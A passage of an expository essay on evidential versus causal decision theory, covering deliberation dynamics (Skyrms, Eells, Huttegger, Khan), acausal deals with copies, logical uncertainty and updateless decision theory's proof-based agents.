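Under CDT, the loop makes no difference to this deal, because refusing is better by 1 whatever the agent believes about its partner. Under EDT, the values of the two acts depend only on r and s, so the loop can change the agent's mind only if r and s themselves change during deliberation. The models below differ mainly in how r and s change.

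Most of them use a rule that Huttegger calls Skyrms's law of motion. With t as the time spent deliberating, the rule for the running deal is that

- dx/dt is positive if V(refuse) > V(comply)
- dx/dt is negative if V(refuse) < V(comply)
- dx/dt is zero if the two are equal.

Under this rule, the agent grows more confident that it will do whatever currently looks best. This is reasonable if it treats the current value of each act as its best estimate of the final value. The rule fixes the direction of change but not the speed. Since V(comply) − V(refuse) = 10(r − s) − 1, x falls while the evidential gap, r − s, is above 0.1 and rises while it is below 0.1.

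| Model | What happens to the gap | Result in the running deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditional credences | It stays the same | Compliance |
| Skyrms | It closes as the agent nears certainty about its act | Usually a stall close to compliance |
| Eells (1984) | As in Skyrms's model, but the agent also feels pressure to decide | Refusal, if Eells is right |
| Huttegger (2023) | It closes wherever deliberation is heading | Refusal |

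### Two models in which the agent does not end up refusing

In the simplest model, the agent learns only about its own act as it deliberates, so r and s stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Complying is therefore worth 8 and refusing 1 throughout. Under the law of motion, x falls toward zero unless the agent starts out certain that it will refuse, so the agent complies.

Huttegger points out that this model leaves out the main idea of the metatickle argument. If Eells was right, r and s should move closer together as the agent learns about its own beliefs and desires.

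Skyrms built this idea into a second model. He assumed that the gap varies continuously with x and shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. Jeffrey and Eells had both suggested something similar, since they thought that an agent is almost certain what it will do at the end of deliberation.

A simple function with this property is r − s = 3.2x(1 − x). The gap is then 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided, as in the first model, and zero when the agent is certain.

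| x, the credence in refusing | Gap | V(comply) − V(refuse) | Direction of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.68 | Rises |
| 0.032 | 0.10 | 0 | Balanced |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.88 | Falls |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 7 | Falls |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | 1.88 | Falls |
| 0.968 | 0.10 | 0 | Balanced |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | −0.68 | Rises |

The two acts are equally good when 3.2x(1 − x) = 0.1, at x ≈ 0.032 and x ≈ 0.968. The lower balance point is stable. If x rises above it, complying looks better and x falls back, and if x falls below it, refusing looks better and x rises again. The upper balance point is unstable because any small change in x leads to a larger one in the same direction.

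An agent therefore ends up refusing only if it starts out more than 96.8% sure that it will refuse. From almost any other starting point it moves toward complying, but it stops when it is about 97% sure that it will comply, because the gap is then too small to make complying better. Huttegger quotes Skyrms's description of the same condition in Newcomb's problem, where the deliberator favors one box but is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

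The exact function doesn't matter much, because any continuous gap that exceeds 0.1 somewhere in the middle and falls to zero at both ends gives a stable balance point on the side of compliance. In Newcomb's problem, where the gap only has to exceed 0.001, the same function makes the agent stall when it is about 99.97% sure of taking one box.

It is not obvious what a stalled agent should do. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that the agent in these models can choose only the plain acts, so a credence of 0.032 in refusing is a state of indecision, not a plan to refuse 3.2% of the time. Huttegger thinks both acts are arguably permissible for the agent, since they have the same expected utility. Permitting both is enough to prevent the hoped-for agreement with CDT, which forbids complying. The stalled agent also doesn't expect to do badly. If it thinks its partner is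 as likely to refuse as it is, r is about 0.97 and s about 0.87, so both acts have an expected utility of about 8.7.

### Eells's appeal to urgency

Eells answered in 1984 with his own model. He kept the assumption that the gap closes as the agent nears certainty, but replaced the law of motion with the agent's attitude toward the urgency of deciding. An agent that wants to decide soon will tend to avoid indecision late in deliberation, so it won't remain stalled. Eells argued that an evidential deliberator of this kind takes both boxes.

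Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of the preferences that EDT is supposed to work from. Adding this information produces a new theory that borrows from EDT, but the metatickle argument was meant to show that EDT itself, or something very close to it, agrees with CDT.

He also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing. In the running deal, an agent stalled at x = 0.032 is already close to certain compliance. To reach certain refusal, it would have to pass through all the values of x up to 0.968, and complying looks better at every one of them. If it wants to stop wavering, the nearest decision is to comply. But as it approaches that decision, refusing comes to look better by almost 1, so its urge to decide would have to overcome a growing preference for refusing. Urgency can explain why an agent leaves the balance point, but something else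 must determine which way it goes.

### Huttegger's independence dynamics

Huttegger keeps the law of motion but rejects Skyrms's other assumption, that deliberation ends when the agent is certain what it will do. An agent might learn all it can about itself and still be undecided. Its act should then no longer be evidence about anything it doesn't influence. In Skyrms's model, the agent can stop deliberating while its act is still evidence about such things.

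He therefore lets r and s change regardless of what happens to x. If r is higher than s, r falls and s rises. Once they are equal, they stay equal. He calls these conditions the independence dynamics.

To see how the two processes interact, suppose that the gap in the running deal starts at 0.8 and halves at each stage of deliberation. Let x follow the rule

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[V(refuse) − V(comply)]

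which is one of many that obey the law of motion. An agent that begins evenly divided then goes through the following changes.

| Stage | Gap | Credence that it will comply | Better act under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 50% | Comply |
| 1 | 0.4 | 99.2% | Comply |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99.9% | Neither |
| 6 | 0.01 | 99.5% | Refuse |
| 10 | 0.001 | 82% | Refuse |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 39% | Refuse |
| 16 | 0.00001 | 1% | Refuse |

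The agent becomes almost certain that it will comply, reverses course at the third stage, and ends up almost certain that it will refuse. In Skyrms's model it would have stopped once the two acts were equally good. Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop thinking just because its options are tied, when its act is still correlated with the partner's and there may be more to learn. He concludes that Skyrms's state of indecision is fragile, because even if the agent did stop there, the smallest further piece of self-knowledge would weaken the correlation, make refusing look better and restart deliberation.

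Huttegger works this out for Newcomb's problem. In the simplest version, the two conditional credences always add up to 1, so they meet at 0.5, and the agent ends up giving even odds that the million is there. This is odd, since the agent is certain it will take both boxes and the predictor is supposed to be good, and Huttegger calls it an artifact of the simplification. When the two credences can vary separately, they may meet anywhere, and on one natural assumption they both go to zero. The corresponding agent in the running deal would end up sure that both it and its partner will refuse.

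On these assumptions, deliberation converges to refusal from almost every starting point, whatever the speeds of the two processes. But the speeds matter if the agent has a deadline. In the example, the agent complies if it must act before the third stage and refuses if it can wait.

### Agents who expect not to be fully effective

Huttegger does not think deliberation always makes the gap vanish. It may keep cycling without producing any information. Some evidence may also be beyond the reach of deliberation, as when you believe that Newcomb's predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do.

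Huttegger says that a person acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. If she knows her beliefs and desires as well as she can and still regards her act as evidence about the prediction, she believes that something hidden from her also affects what she will do, so she doesn't think she is acting with integrity. Huttegger describes her as being of two minds, partly reasoning about what to do and partly observing herself as an outsider would. In his view, EDT and CDT conflict only for people like this, who do not expect to be fully effective as agents.

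The theories can agree even when self-knowledge is incomplete, as long as it brings the gap below the threshold at which an evidential agent changes its choice. That threshold is 0.1 in the running deal and 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. If self-knowledge reduces the gap only to 0.05, an evidential agent will still take one box but will refuse the deal. Self-knowledge therefore undermines the evidential case for acausal deals more easily than the case for one-boxing, unless the partner has much more to gain than the agent has to lose.

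Hidden influences can also affect the choices of people who follow CDT. Huttegger thinks they are in the same uncomfortable position, except that CDT uses unconditional credences, so its recommendation is the same regardless. As he puts it, they may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

He compares his conclusion with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's stronger view that a person's present choice is never evidence, for that person at that time, about anything in the past. If Ramsey was right, no player of Newcomb's game could treat one-boxing as evidence that the million is there. The implications for acausal deals are less clear, because a partner in another universe does not choose before the agent in any ordinary sense.

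### Khan's test with Death in Damascus

Khan asks whether Huttegger's method works when neither act dominates. In a well-known problem, Death tells a woman in Damascus, whom Khan names Tereza, that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, a reliable predictor, has already written down where he will look. Survival adds 10 to her payoff, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
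|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

These are the four payoffs of the running deal, arranged differently. If Death is right 99% of the time, staying has an evidential value of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so EDT recommends staying. As soon as a follower of CDT leans toward one city, she thinks Death is probably going there, and the other looks better. According to Khan, more sophisticated versions of CDT recommend fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Khan asks whether an evidential deliberator would reach the same answer.

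Let a be Tereza's credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the same credence given that she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the two are equal when a + f = 0.9, and staying is better when the sum is higher.

Huttegger requires a and f to approach each other but leaves open how. Khan argues that they should move at the same rate and meet at their average, since both reflect Death's reliability and neither is a better guide than the other. Their sum then never changes. If it starts above 0.9, Tereza will stay, and if it starts below, she will flee. If it is exactly 0.9, her credence about what she will do does not change. Deliberation makes her act uninformative about Death without affecting which act she prefers, so what she does depends entirely on her initial credences.

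The agent could reach the causal answer only if a and f took a less direct path and became equal just when her credence in fleeing had the right value. Khan thinks this looks forced and concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories.

The difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the balance between the options depends on the difference between the two conditional credences. In Khan's general formula, taking one box and taking both are equally good when this difference is c/(a − b), where c is the sum in the transparent box and a and b are now the two possible sums in the opaque box. The running deal has the same structure, with c = 1 and a − b = 10, so the threshold is 1/10. Any process that brings the difference down to zero must pass through this value, so the details of the process don't affect where it ends.

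The starting values of r and s do matter for some other deals. In the modified deal used earlier, where an agent who refuses while its partner complies gets 8 instead of 10, complying and refusing are equally good when 10r − 8s = 1. If r and s meet at their average, starting values of 0.9 and 0.2 lead to 0.55. Complying is then worth 4.5 and refusing 4.4, so the agent complies. Starting values of 0.7 and 0.1 lead to 0.4, where complying is worth 3 and refusing 3.2, so the agent favors complying at first but ends up refusing. Huttegger's result therefore gives no general reason to expect refusal in deals where complying is the best reply to a partner who complies.

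### Whether the models explain the fading

The models assume, rather than show, that the correlation fades, and work out what follows. Skyrms stipulated that the gap vanishes at certainty, and Huttegger built the fading into his equations for r and s. His reason for them is that deliberation generates information about the agent's attitudes. Whether that information closes the gap depends on what links the agent's choice to the partner's.

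For some links, such as the shared reasoning style in the earlier example, the fading follows from the rules of probability alone. The gap shrinks as the agent becomes surer that it has the style. When the gap drops below 0.1, the agent still gives itself an 11% chance of refusing. The example supports Huttegger against Skyrms, since the act stops being useful evidence well before the agent is certain what it will do.

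But the derivation needs the partners' choices to be independent once the style is known. A partner who deliberates in parallel may be similar at every step, including the steps that neither of them has taken yet. Suppose the agent has nearly finished and is 97% sure that it will comply. The other 3% is the chance that its last step will turn up a decisive reason to refuse. If it does, the chance that the partner's last step turns up the same reason is 0.9. Suppose the partner's overall chance of refusing is also 3%. Then

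s = 0.1

r = 1 − (0.03 − 0.027)/0.97 ≈ 0.997

The gap is about 0.9, although Skyrms's function would put it at 0.09 for the same x. Complying is worth about 9 and refusing about 1, so deliberation doesn't stall. The arithmetic is much like that for van Fraassen's prisoners, but nothing here happens by accident. The agent doesn't yet know what it will decide, but it will do what it decides to do, for reasons it accepts, and it has integrity in Huttegger's sense.

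If the partners' last steps were independent, the partner would have a 3% chance of refusing regardless of what the agent did, and the gap would be zero. So the correlation would fade if the partners were alike in the early stages of deliberation, in what they start out wanting or believing, but went through the final stages independently. The agent could then learn everything it shares with its partner before choosing. If they are also alike in the last step, the agent learns the last of what they share only by deciding, and until then its choice remains evidence about the partner's choice.

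Skyrms proved in 1990 that the correlation cannot fade for a coherent agent in the extreme case, where the partner is certain to choose as the agent does. Suppose the agent starts out certain that the choices will match, but halfway through deliberation gives them a 50% chance of differing. At the start, it would give away for nothing a ticket that pays $1 if the choices differ. Later it would pay 50 cents to get the ticket back. It would then have lost 50 cents for certain, although each transaction seemed fair to it at the time. To avoid this, it has to keep r at 1 and s at 0 for as long as both acts remain possible. Complying is then worth 9 and refusing 0 throughout.

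Skyrms proved that no coherent model in which the conditional credences change continuously can make the evidential and causal values agree in the limit from every coherent starting point. He allowed that this might not be decisive, since a defender of the metatickle argument could deny that the special kind of rational agent it concerns may begin with credences from which the values fail to converge. Huttegger's result covers almost all starting points, and he notes that in many models, an agent that starts at one of the extreme exceptions never leaves it.

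When the partner is not certain to match, the gap can close, but coherence still limits what the agent can expect. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms argues that if an agent regards deliberation as a way of learning, its current credences must equal the average of those it expects to have afterward. Suppose the agent now thinks that it and its partner are each equally likely to comply or refuse, and that there is a 90% chance they will match. If it expects to finish deliberating certain of its own act, its final credence that the partner complies must average 0.9 across the endings in which the agent complies and 0.1 across those in which the agent refuses. The gap may close by the end of deliberation, whichever act the agent settles on, but the way deliberation ends is then as good evidence about the partner as the act was before.

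The same condition rules out an agent that is undecided yet knows that its deliberation will lead to refusal. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Each of these models can describe only an agent that hasn't worked out how its deliberation will end. An agent that understood Huttegger's model, and knew that it applied, would be certain of refusing before it began deliberating.

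A further difficulty is that a follower of EDT may not want to finish deliberating, because she will sometimes pay to avoid information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, turning down free information before making a decision never increases expected utility. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for CDT but fails for EDT. Suppose Newcomb's experimenter offers players a peek into the opaque box and predicts just as accurately for those who receive the offer. An evidential player would refuse, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that would be a sign that the opaque box was empty.

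An agent facing the running deal with r at 0.9 and s at 0.1 is in a similar position. If it stops deliberating and complies, it expects 8. If it expects further deliberation to end in refusal, continuing is worth only 1 by its present credences. Skyrms concludes that EDT is inconsistent with a general requirement to keep updating until one's decision is stable, because an evidential agent can assign that policy a negative value. He meant this as a criticism of evidentialists who rely on ratifiability, but a defender of acausal deals could use it as a reason to stop deliberating early.

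Stopping deliberation early is harder than declining to look into a box, because an agent can't always choose what it notices about itself. Armendt holds that an agent should use any information it acquires before it chooses. Once an agent has seen that its choice gives no further evidence about its partner, it can't go back to the credences that made complying worth 8. If the partner is similar only in its early inclinations, the agent could reach that point after very little thought.

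## Partners whose choices come from the same computation

Two reasoners whose choices come from the same computation are alike through the last step of their reasoning. Suppose the agent and its partner are two runs of one deterministic program with the same input. Both runs must give the same output, so each complies if and only if the other does. Eells's argument fails for such partners because knowing one's own beliefs and desires doesn't make the two choices independent.

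### What a metatickle leaves open

Let T be everything the agent knows about its own type, including its beliefs, desires, reasoning style and program text. Before it finishes reasoning, the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of complying, based on T. It gives its partner the same chance. These two probabilities don't determine how the two choices are related.

| | Choices independent given T | Same computation |
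|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Only the agent complies | 0.09 | 0 |
| Only the partner complies | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both refuse | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| r | 0.9 | 1 |
| s | 0.9 | 0 |
| V(comply) | 8 | 9 |
| V(refuse) | 9 | 0 |

The first column repeats the result for partners who share only a reasoning style. In the second column, the evidential gap is 1, its maximum, even though the agent knows its type completely.

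Eells's derivation assumed that once the agent knows whether the common cause is present, its act makes no difference to the probability of the state. This is reasonable for two patients with the same gene, whose lives are separate afterward, but false for two runs of the same program. Suppose the common cause is whatever put the program in both places. The partner then complies with probability 0.9 given that cause and T, but with probability 1 given also that the agent complies.

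The program's output does screen off the two choices from each other. But the agent can't use the output as it would use an urge or a belief, which it could notice before deciding, because learning the output is the same as learning what it has decided.

The gap also doesn't depend on how confident the agent is that it will comply. Skyrms proved that if a coherent agent is certain of a match, the gap stays at 1 as long as both acts remain possible.

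### A physical cause and a logical link

Oesterheld calls the link between two runs of a program logical. If the agent's algorithm outputs "cooperate", it follows logically that every other run of that algorithm in the same situation outputs "cooperate" too. The link therefore needs no common cause, unlike the link between a choice and an illness in the medical cases.

He applies this to a version of the donation game in which the other 19 players are exact copies of the agent. In a deterministic world, copies in exactly the same situation make the same decision. The player is therefore choosing between a world where the algorithm returns C and everyone gets $38, and a world where it returns D and everyone gets $5. No player can get the $43 that a lone defector would earn. Choosing at random doesn't get around this, because a deterministic program produces the same "random" numbers in every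 run.

Hofstadter's two schoolchildren, who divide 507 by 13 in different counties, are linked in the same way. Their answers match because both divided correctly, whether or not they had the same teacher. Physical history matters as evidence, because it is usually how we know that two programs are the same. Someone who watched a program being copied has excellent evidence that the two runs will match. An agent that guesses that a program like its own exists in another universe has much weaker evidence, but if the guess is right, the match is just as exact.

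CDT's recommendation, however, depends on whether the copies exist yet. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player learns in the morning that someone will copy her overnight and that she will play the donation game against the copies the next day. CDT recommends that she commit to cooperating before she is copied, because the copies will inherit her commitment. If she doesn't, CDT recommends that she and all the copies defect the next day. If the copies already exist somewhere far away, CDT gives her no reason to commit. These recommendations differ even though her choice matches the copies' choices equally well in all three situations.

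The evidential argument is most intuitive when the copies are so far apart that not even light could pass between them before both have chosen. If an agent follows CDT and has a credence of 0.01 that the other copy will comply, it values complying at −0.9 and refusing at 0.1, even though it knows that it would get 9 if it complied.

A defender of CDT will answer, as before, that the figure is meant only for comparing the two acts with the partner's choice held fixed. An evidentialist objects that this comparison always includes an outcome the shared program rules out. But a deterministic agent's program rules out every act except one, so any comparison between acts requires supposing something false. The two sides disagree about what to suppose. The evidentialist supposes that the program's output is different in both places, while the defender of CDT supposes that the act is different in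 only one of them.

For the same reason, the fixed output doesn't show that the copies have no real choice. If determinism is true, the outcome of an ordinary decision is also fixed in advance, and people still have to deliberate to reach it. Running the same computation a second time doesn't make the first run any less of a choice.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a rule that falls between causal decision theory and EDT. To evaluate an act, the agent assumes that the act is compatible with all the facts its decision does not causally affect, and asks how likely a good outcome is in worlds where it performs the act and those facts hold. If these facts determine the act, the rule agrees with EDT. In a deal between copies, the unaffected facts include the program and its input. Compliance is compatible with those facts only if the program outputs "comply" on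 that input, in which case the partner complies too. An agent could therefore accept the evidential argument for deals between copies while holding that causes matter in other cases.

### An agent that can work out its own act

The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 face a serious objection. A deterministic program's output follows logically from the program and its input, and standard probability theory gives probability 1 to whatever follows from facts that have probability 1. An ideally rational agent that knew its program and input would therefore be certain of its act from the start.

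If the output is "comply", the agent's credence that it will refuse is 0, so s and V(refuse) are undefined. The agent knows that it will comply, but it can't conclude that complying is better than refusing. If the output is "refuse", V(comply) is undefined instead, and EDT gives no grounds for calling the refusal a mistake.

The problem also arises outside acausal deals. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own source code and is certain that it will take the five. To calculate what it would get by taking the ten, it has to condition on an event of probability zero, so the result may be any number. If that number is less than five, the agent takes the five, which makes its belief about itself correct even though the choice is obviously bad.

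In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018), who had defended EDT in an earlier post, counts EDT's need to condition on the impossible as an important argument for CDT. CDT's values are always defined, so an agent that follows it takes the ten. But CDT has a related difficulty. An agent bound to take the ten could take the five only if a physical law failed, and a world where that happens might differ from ours in other ways the agent cares about.

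### Limits on foreseeing one's own reasoning

One reply is that no real agent can do what the objection describes. To predict its act by running its own program, an agent would also have to run the part that makes the prediction, which would have to run the program again, and so on without end. Shortcuts might work for some programs, but none can work for all of them, because a program could apply the shortcut to itself and then do the opposite of what the shortcut predicted. In general, an agent learns what it will conclude by finishing its reasoning.

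Until then, the agent is like someone who knows how to divide 507 by 13 but hasn't done it yet, and so is uncertain about something that follows from what she already knows. This is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory rules it out because it assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth. If we allow logical uncertainty, an agent can know T in full and still give both outputs some probability, so r is 1 and s is 0.

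Evidence about a logical fact works much like ordinary evidence while the fact is unknown. Oesterheld imagines a predictor who tells someone that the hundredth digit of pi will be 7 if she raises her arm and 1 if she doesn't. If she trusts the predictor and doesn't know the digit, raising her arm is evidence that it is 7, though nobody thinks she can change it. Once she looks up the digit, raising her arm is no longer evidence about it.

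An agent may also foresee its decision much more quickly. It can reason that it follows EDT, its partner is a copy, and EDT favors complying with copies, so presumably both will comply. This takes a few seconds and leaves the agent nearly certain of what it will do. The argument is itself part of the computation, so the partner has just gone through it too. If the agent then considers refusing because its partner will comply anyway, so does the partner, and if the agent ends up refusing, they both do. Near-certainty therefore doesn't weaken the case for complying, provided the agent is sure that both runs will do what they compute.

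Isaacs and Levinstein's complaint that evidentialists profit from ignorance has less force here than it does for an agent that hasn't noticed what it believes. That agent could learn more about itself before choosing, but an agent that doesn't yet know its program's output can't remove its ignorance before it chooses. This reply doesn't help if EDT is meant as a theory of ideal rationality, because it is strange for a theory of perfect reasoners to offer guidance only to imperfect ones.

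### Small chances of error

Another way to avoid conditioning on probability zero is to allow for mistakes. Hardware can fail, so an agent should never be completely certain that it will do what its program outputs. Both acts then have positive probability, so both values are defined.

This fixes the arithmetic, but it doesn't necessarily make the deal worthwhile. Suppose the agent knows that the program's output is "comply", and each run has an independent 1% chance of doing the opposite. Then r and s are both 0.99, so complying is worth 8.9 and refusing is worth 9.9. The same problem comes up in the comments on Vladimir Slepnev's 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Random errors have the intended effect only if the copies make them together, which Slepnev thinks is unrealistic in a prisoner's dilemma. Van Fraassen stipulated that his prisoners' slips matched.

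When errors are independent, the gap depends on how unsure the agent still is about the output. The error rate in the next table is fixed at 1%.

| Credence that the output is "refuse" | Gap | V(comply) − V(refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |

If an agent found itself refusing, either the program output "refuse", in which case the partner has almost certainly refused too, or the agent slipped, which is no evidence about the partner. If a slip is much more likely, refusing is hardly bad news. When both chances are small, the gap is roughly the credence that the output is "refuse" divided by the sum of that credence and the error rate. Complying is then better if the credence is more than about a ninth of the error rate. An agent with unreliable hardware can therefore do better by refusing if it is confident enough that the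 program's output is "comply".

Evidentialists can avoid this by having the agent evaluate the conclusion of its reasoning, not the movement that follows. The agent expects 8.91 if the program outputs "comply", since each run then complies with probability 0.99, and 0.09 if it outputs "refuse". The slips now make almost no difference. But this comparison works only if the agent gives both outputs some probability, so it depends on logical uncertainty again.

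*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* treats errors as a mathematical device. It considers beliefs that give every possibility a nonzero probability, and lets these approach the agent's actual beliefs. However unlikely the agent is to take the ten-dollar bill, it expects $10 if it does. Certainty about taking the five is therefore no longer self-confirming, and the post proves that such an agent takes the ten.

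Spohn's similar limit for mutual compliance made joint refusal far likelier than either mixed outcome, so the gap approached 1. If each run instead errs independently with a tiny probability ε, joint refusal has probability ε² and each mixed outcome has probability of about ε, so the gap approaches 0. Taking a limit guarantees that the values are defined, but they still depend on how the vanishing errors are assumed to be correlated. The post lists games between several such agents among its open questions.

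### The rule against proving one's own act

A third remedy comes from work on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best when it ignores some of what it has learned. In one simple model, the agent is a program with access to its own source code and a description of its world. For each act, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I do this, my payoff is u". It then performs the act with the highest proven payoff.

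Logicians count "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false, so an agent that can prove it won't comply can also prove that if it complies, it will lose a fortune. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how such a spurious proof can determine an agent's choice between $5 and $10. The same steps apply to the running deal with a copy, where complying actually yields 9 and refusing yields 0.

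1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent refuses.
2. There is then also a proof that complying yields −1, because the agent does not comply.
3. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in an order that turns up this one before the correct proof that complying yields 9, and suppose it knows this. It compares −1 with 0 and refuses.
4. The agent has now shown that if there is a proof that it refuses, it refuses.
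5. Löb's theorem holds that when a formal system such as Peano arithmetic proves that a statement is true if provable, the system also proves the statement itself. So there is a proof that the agent refuses.

The agent and its copy therefore both refuse, and each gets 0. They do badly because they know too much about the order of their own search, not because they made an error in logic.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to prevent this, known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act immediately. As long as the formal system never proves anything false, there can be no proof that the agent won't comply, because such a proof would cause it to comply. For the same reason, there can be no proof that it won't refuse. The only payoffs it can then prove are the correct ones, 9 and 0, so it complies.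 *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses this reasoning to prove that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and points out that the proof carries over to a symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

The agent's act is still determinate. An outside observer who assumes that the formal system is sound can work out that the agent will comply, but the agent can't use this argument because the system can't prove its own soundness. The agent's ignorance of its own act is therefore due to logic, not lack of time. However, the model is very idealized because it relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists.

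For a simple class of such agents, Benson-Tilsen proves that playing chicken, or searching in an order that has the same effect, is the only search strategy that guarantees the best act. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless has doubts about the rule. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, because performing any act with probability zero may raise its probability only to an infinitely small value. Benson-Tilsen takes these problems as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty. *EDT solves 5 and 10* points out another oddity, that models of this kind represent the acts an agent won't perform by situations in which false statements hold, such as the statement that arithmetic is inconsistent.

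The rule can also do harm by blocking the tickle defense where evidentialists need it. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) describes an investment program that receives a demand for money from a researcher who predicts it very well. The researcher sends the demand only if either a scandal is about to damage the program's investments or the program is going to pay, but not both. Paying is therefore evidence that there is no scandal, though it doesn't prevent one. In a comment on the post, Abram Demski considers whether the program could reason that it already knows it is the type that pays, so paying would tell it nothing new. He concludes that a program that plays chicken can't, since it can never prove that it will pay. It therefore pays because of the same uncertainty about its own choice that allows it to cooperate with a copy.

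Oesterheld favors the updateless approach for a different reason that doesn't require the agent to stay ignorant. If all the players in the postal worker's game had decided beforehand to cooperate whatever he told them, his forecasts of defection could not have been self-fulfilling. Likewise, an agent that discovered its own output early could comply because complying was the best policy before the discovery. This approach gives up EDT's rule of choosing by one's current credences, and it assumes some earlier standpoint from which the output was still uncertain.

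### Conditional credences that nothing can correct

Under logical uncertainty, it is unclear whether an agent's conditional credences can be wrong. An agent unsure about a sum can calculate it and correct itself. But a conditional credence such as "if my program complies, my partner's will too" can be tested only if the agent complies. If the agent refuses, it was always mathematically impossible for the program to comply in that situation, and no one can ever find out what the partner would have done.

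Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's programs, which are similar but not identical. Alice thinks Bob would comply with probability 0.5 if she complied and 0.45 if she refused. That difference is too small to make complying worthwhile, so she refuses. Bob, after studying the same two programs, thinks her compliance would have made his very likely. They could agree about every theorem either ever proves and still disagree about these probabilities. So they might miss a deal they both want, without either discovering a mistake.

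Discussing it might not help them. If Alice announces that she will comply with anyone who does a certain thing, Bob still has to use his own habits of inference to judge what the announcement implies about her program's behavior in cases that may never arise. Agents that play many games could get evidence about the act that looks worse by sometimes trying it, but this could also break up cooperation that was going well. If the partner is out of reach, an agent gets no evidence from the deal, whatever it tries.

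The evidential gap therefore depends on the reasoner's beliefs as well as on the two programs. Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple rule for how decisions correlate, beyond whatever follows from a general theory of decision and of inductive reasoning by agents who are part of the world they reason about. He similarly thinks that the answers probably depend on the reasoner's prior credences. Any theory built on credences depends on priors, but this is more troubling here because experience, which usually brings people with different priors closer together, may not do so in this case. Capable reasoners may still converge if the habits of thought that work best in mathematics also lead to the same judgments about acts that nobody performs.

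The problem does not arise for exact copies. The agent can prove that the two runs have the same output without knowing what it is, just as one can tell that two correct divisions of 507 by 13 give the same answer without working it out. The copy also has the same credences, so if one finds the deal attractive, both do.

### Evidence or logical causation

Someone who would cooperate with a copy doesn't have to accept EDT. She could instead broaden her notion of causation, treating her choice as determining the output of the program they both run, and the partner's act as depending on that output. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory takes roughly this approach. Oesterheld groups it with Spohn's revised version of CDT because both recommend cooperating with copies and chewing the protective gum.

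Participants in online discussions of decision theory disagree about whether such a "logical CDT" differs from EDT with logical uncertainty. The argument that they coincide starts from the tickle defense, according to which an agent's act is no longer evidence about genes or lesions once the agent takes account of its desires, its beliefs and its reasoning so far. The only remaining correlations run through the part of the computation the agent hasn't finished, and logical CDT counts those too.

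A case that separates the theories would need a logical fact that affects both the agent's choice and something the agent seems unable to influence. One attempt uses an unknown fact about which laws of physics are most probable. The laws might influence both the number of planets and the taste for chewing gum that creatures evolve. But they would influence the choice through the taste, so an agent that already knows its own taste learns nothing about the number of planets from choosing to chew.

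Fallenstein's investment program seems to be a better test. Whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on the program's output, even in the wider sense, so the program should not pay under logical CDT. Under EDT it should pay, as long as it gives both acts some probability. The tickle defense can't remove the correlation between the scandal and the payment by identifying a common cause, because there isn't one. The two are independent until the demand arrives, and they become correlated because the researcher sends it only in certain combinations of the two. The theories therefore do seem to differ, though not about copies.

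Logical CDT also needs a map of which mathematical facts depend on which others, and nobody knows how to draw one in general. EDT lacks the credences it needs conditional on false mathematical statements. In a deal with an exact copy, the theorem that both runs have the same output is enough for either theory, provided the agent doesn't yet know that output.

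## How much correlation remains with partners who are not copies

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires partners whose values differ from the agent's, so they cannot be copies of the agent. No theorem guarantees that two such agents will choose alike. The evidential gap lies between 0 and 1, and its size depends on how much the agent already knows about its partner and its own reasons for choosing.

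The choices of near-copies stay strongly correlated as long as the differences between them don't affect their reasoning. In his donation game, Oesterheld imagines near-copies of whom one has lost a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, one reads the rules in Times New Roman, and another reads them in Arial.

### Reasons that the partner does not share

People often infer what one person will do from what another has done, and they do so by considering the reasons for the act. In an example from Oesterheld, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob later hurts his left arm, people expect him to bandage that arm, not his right arm or Anna's. Anna knows she used the bandage to stop the bleeding, so she doesn't take her act as evidence that people in general are about to bandage things.

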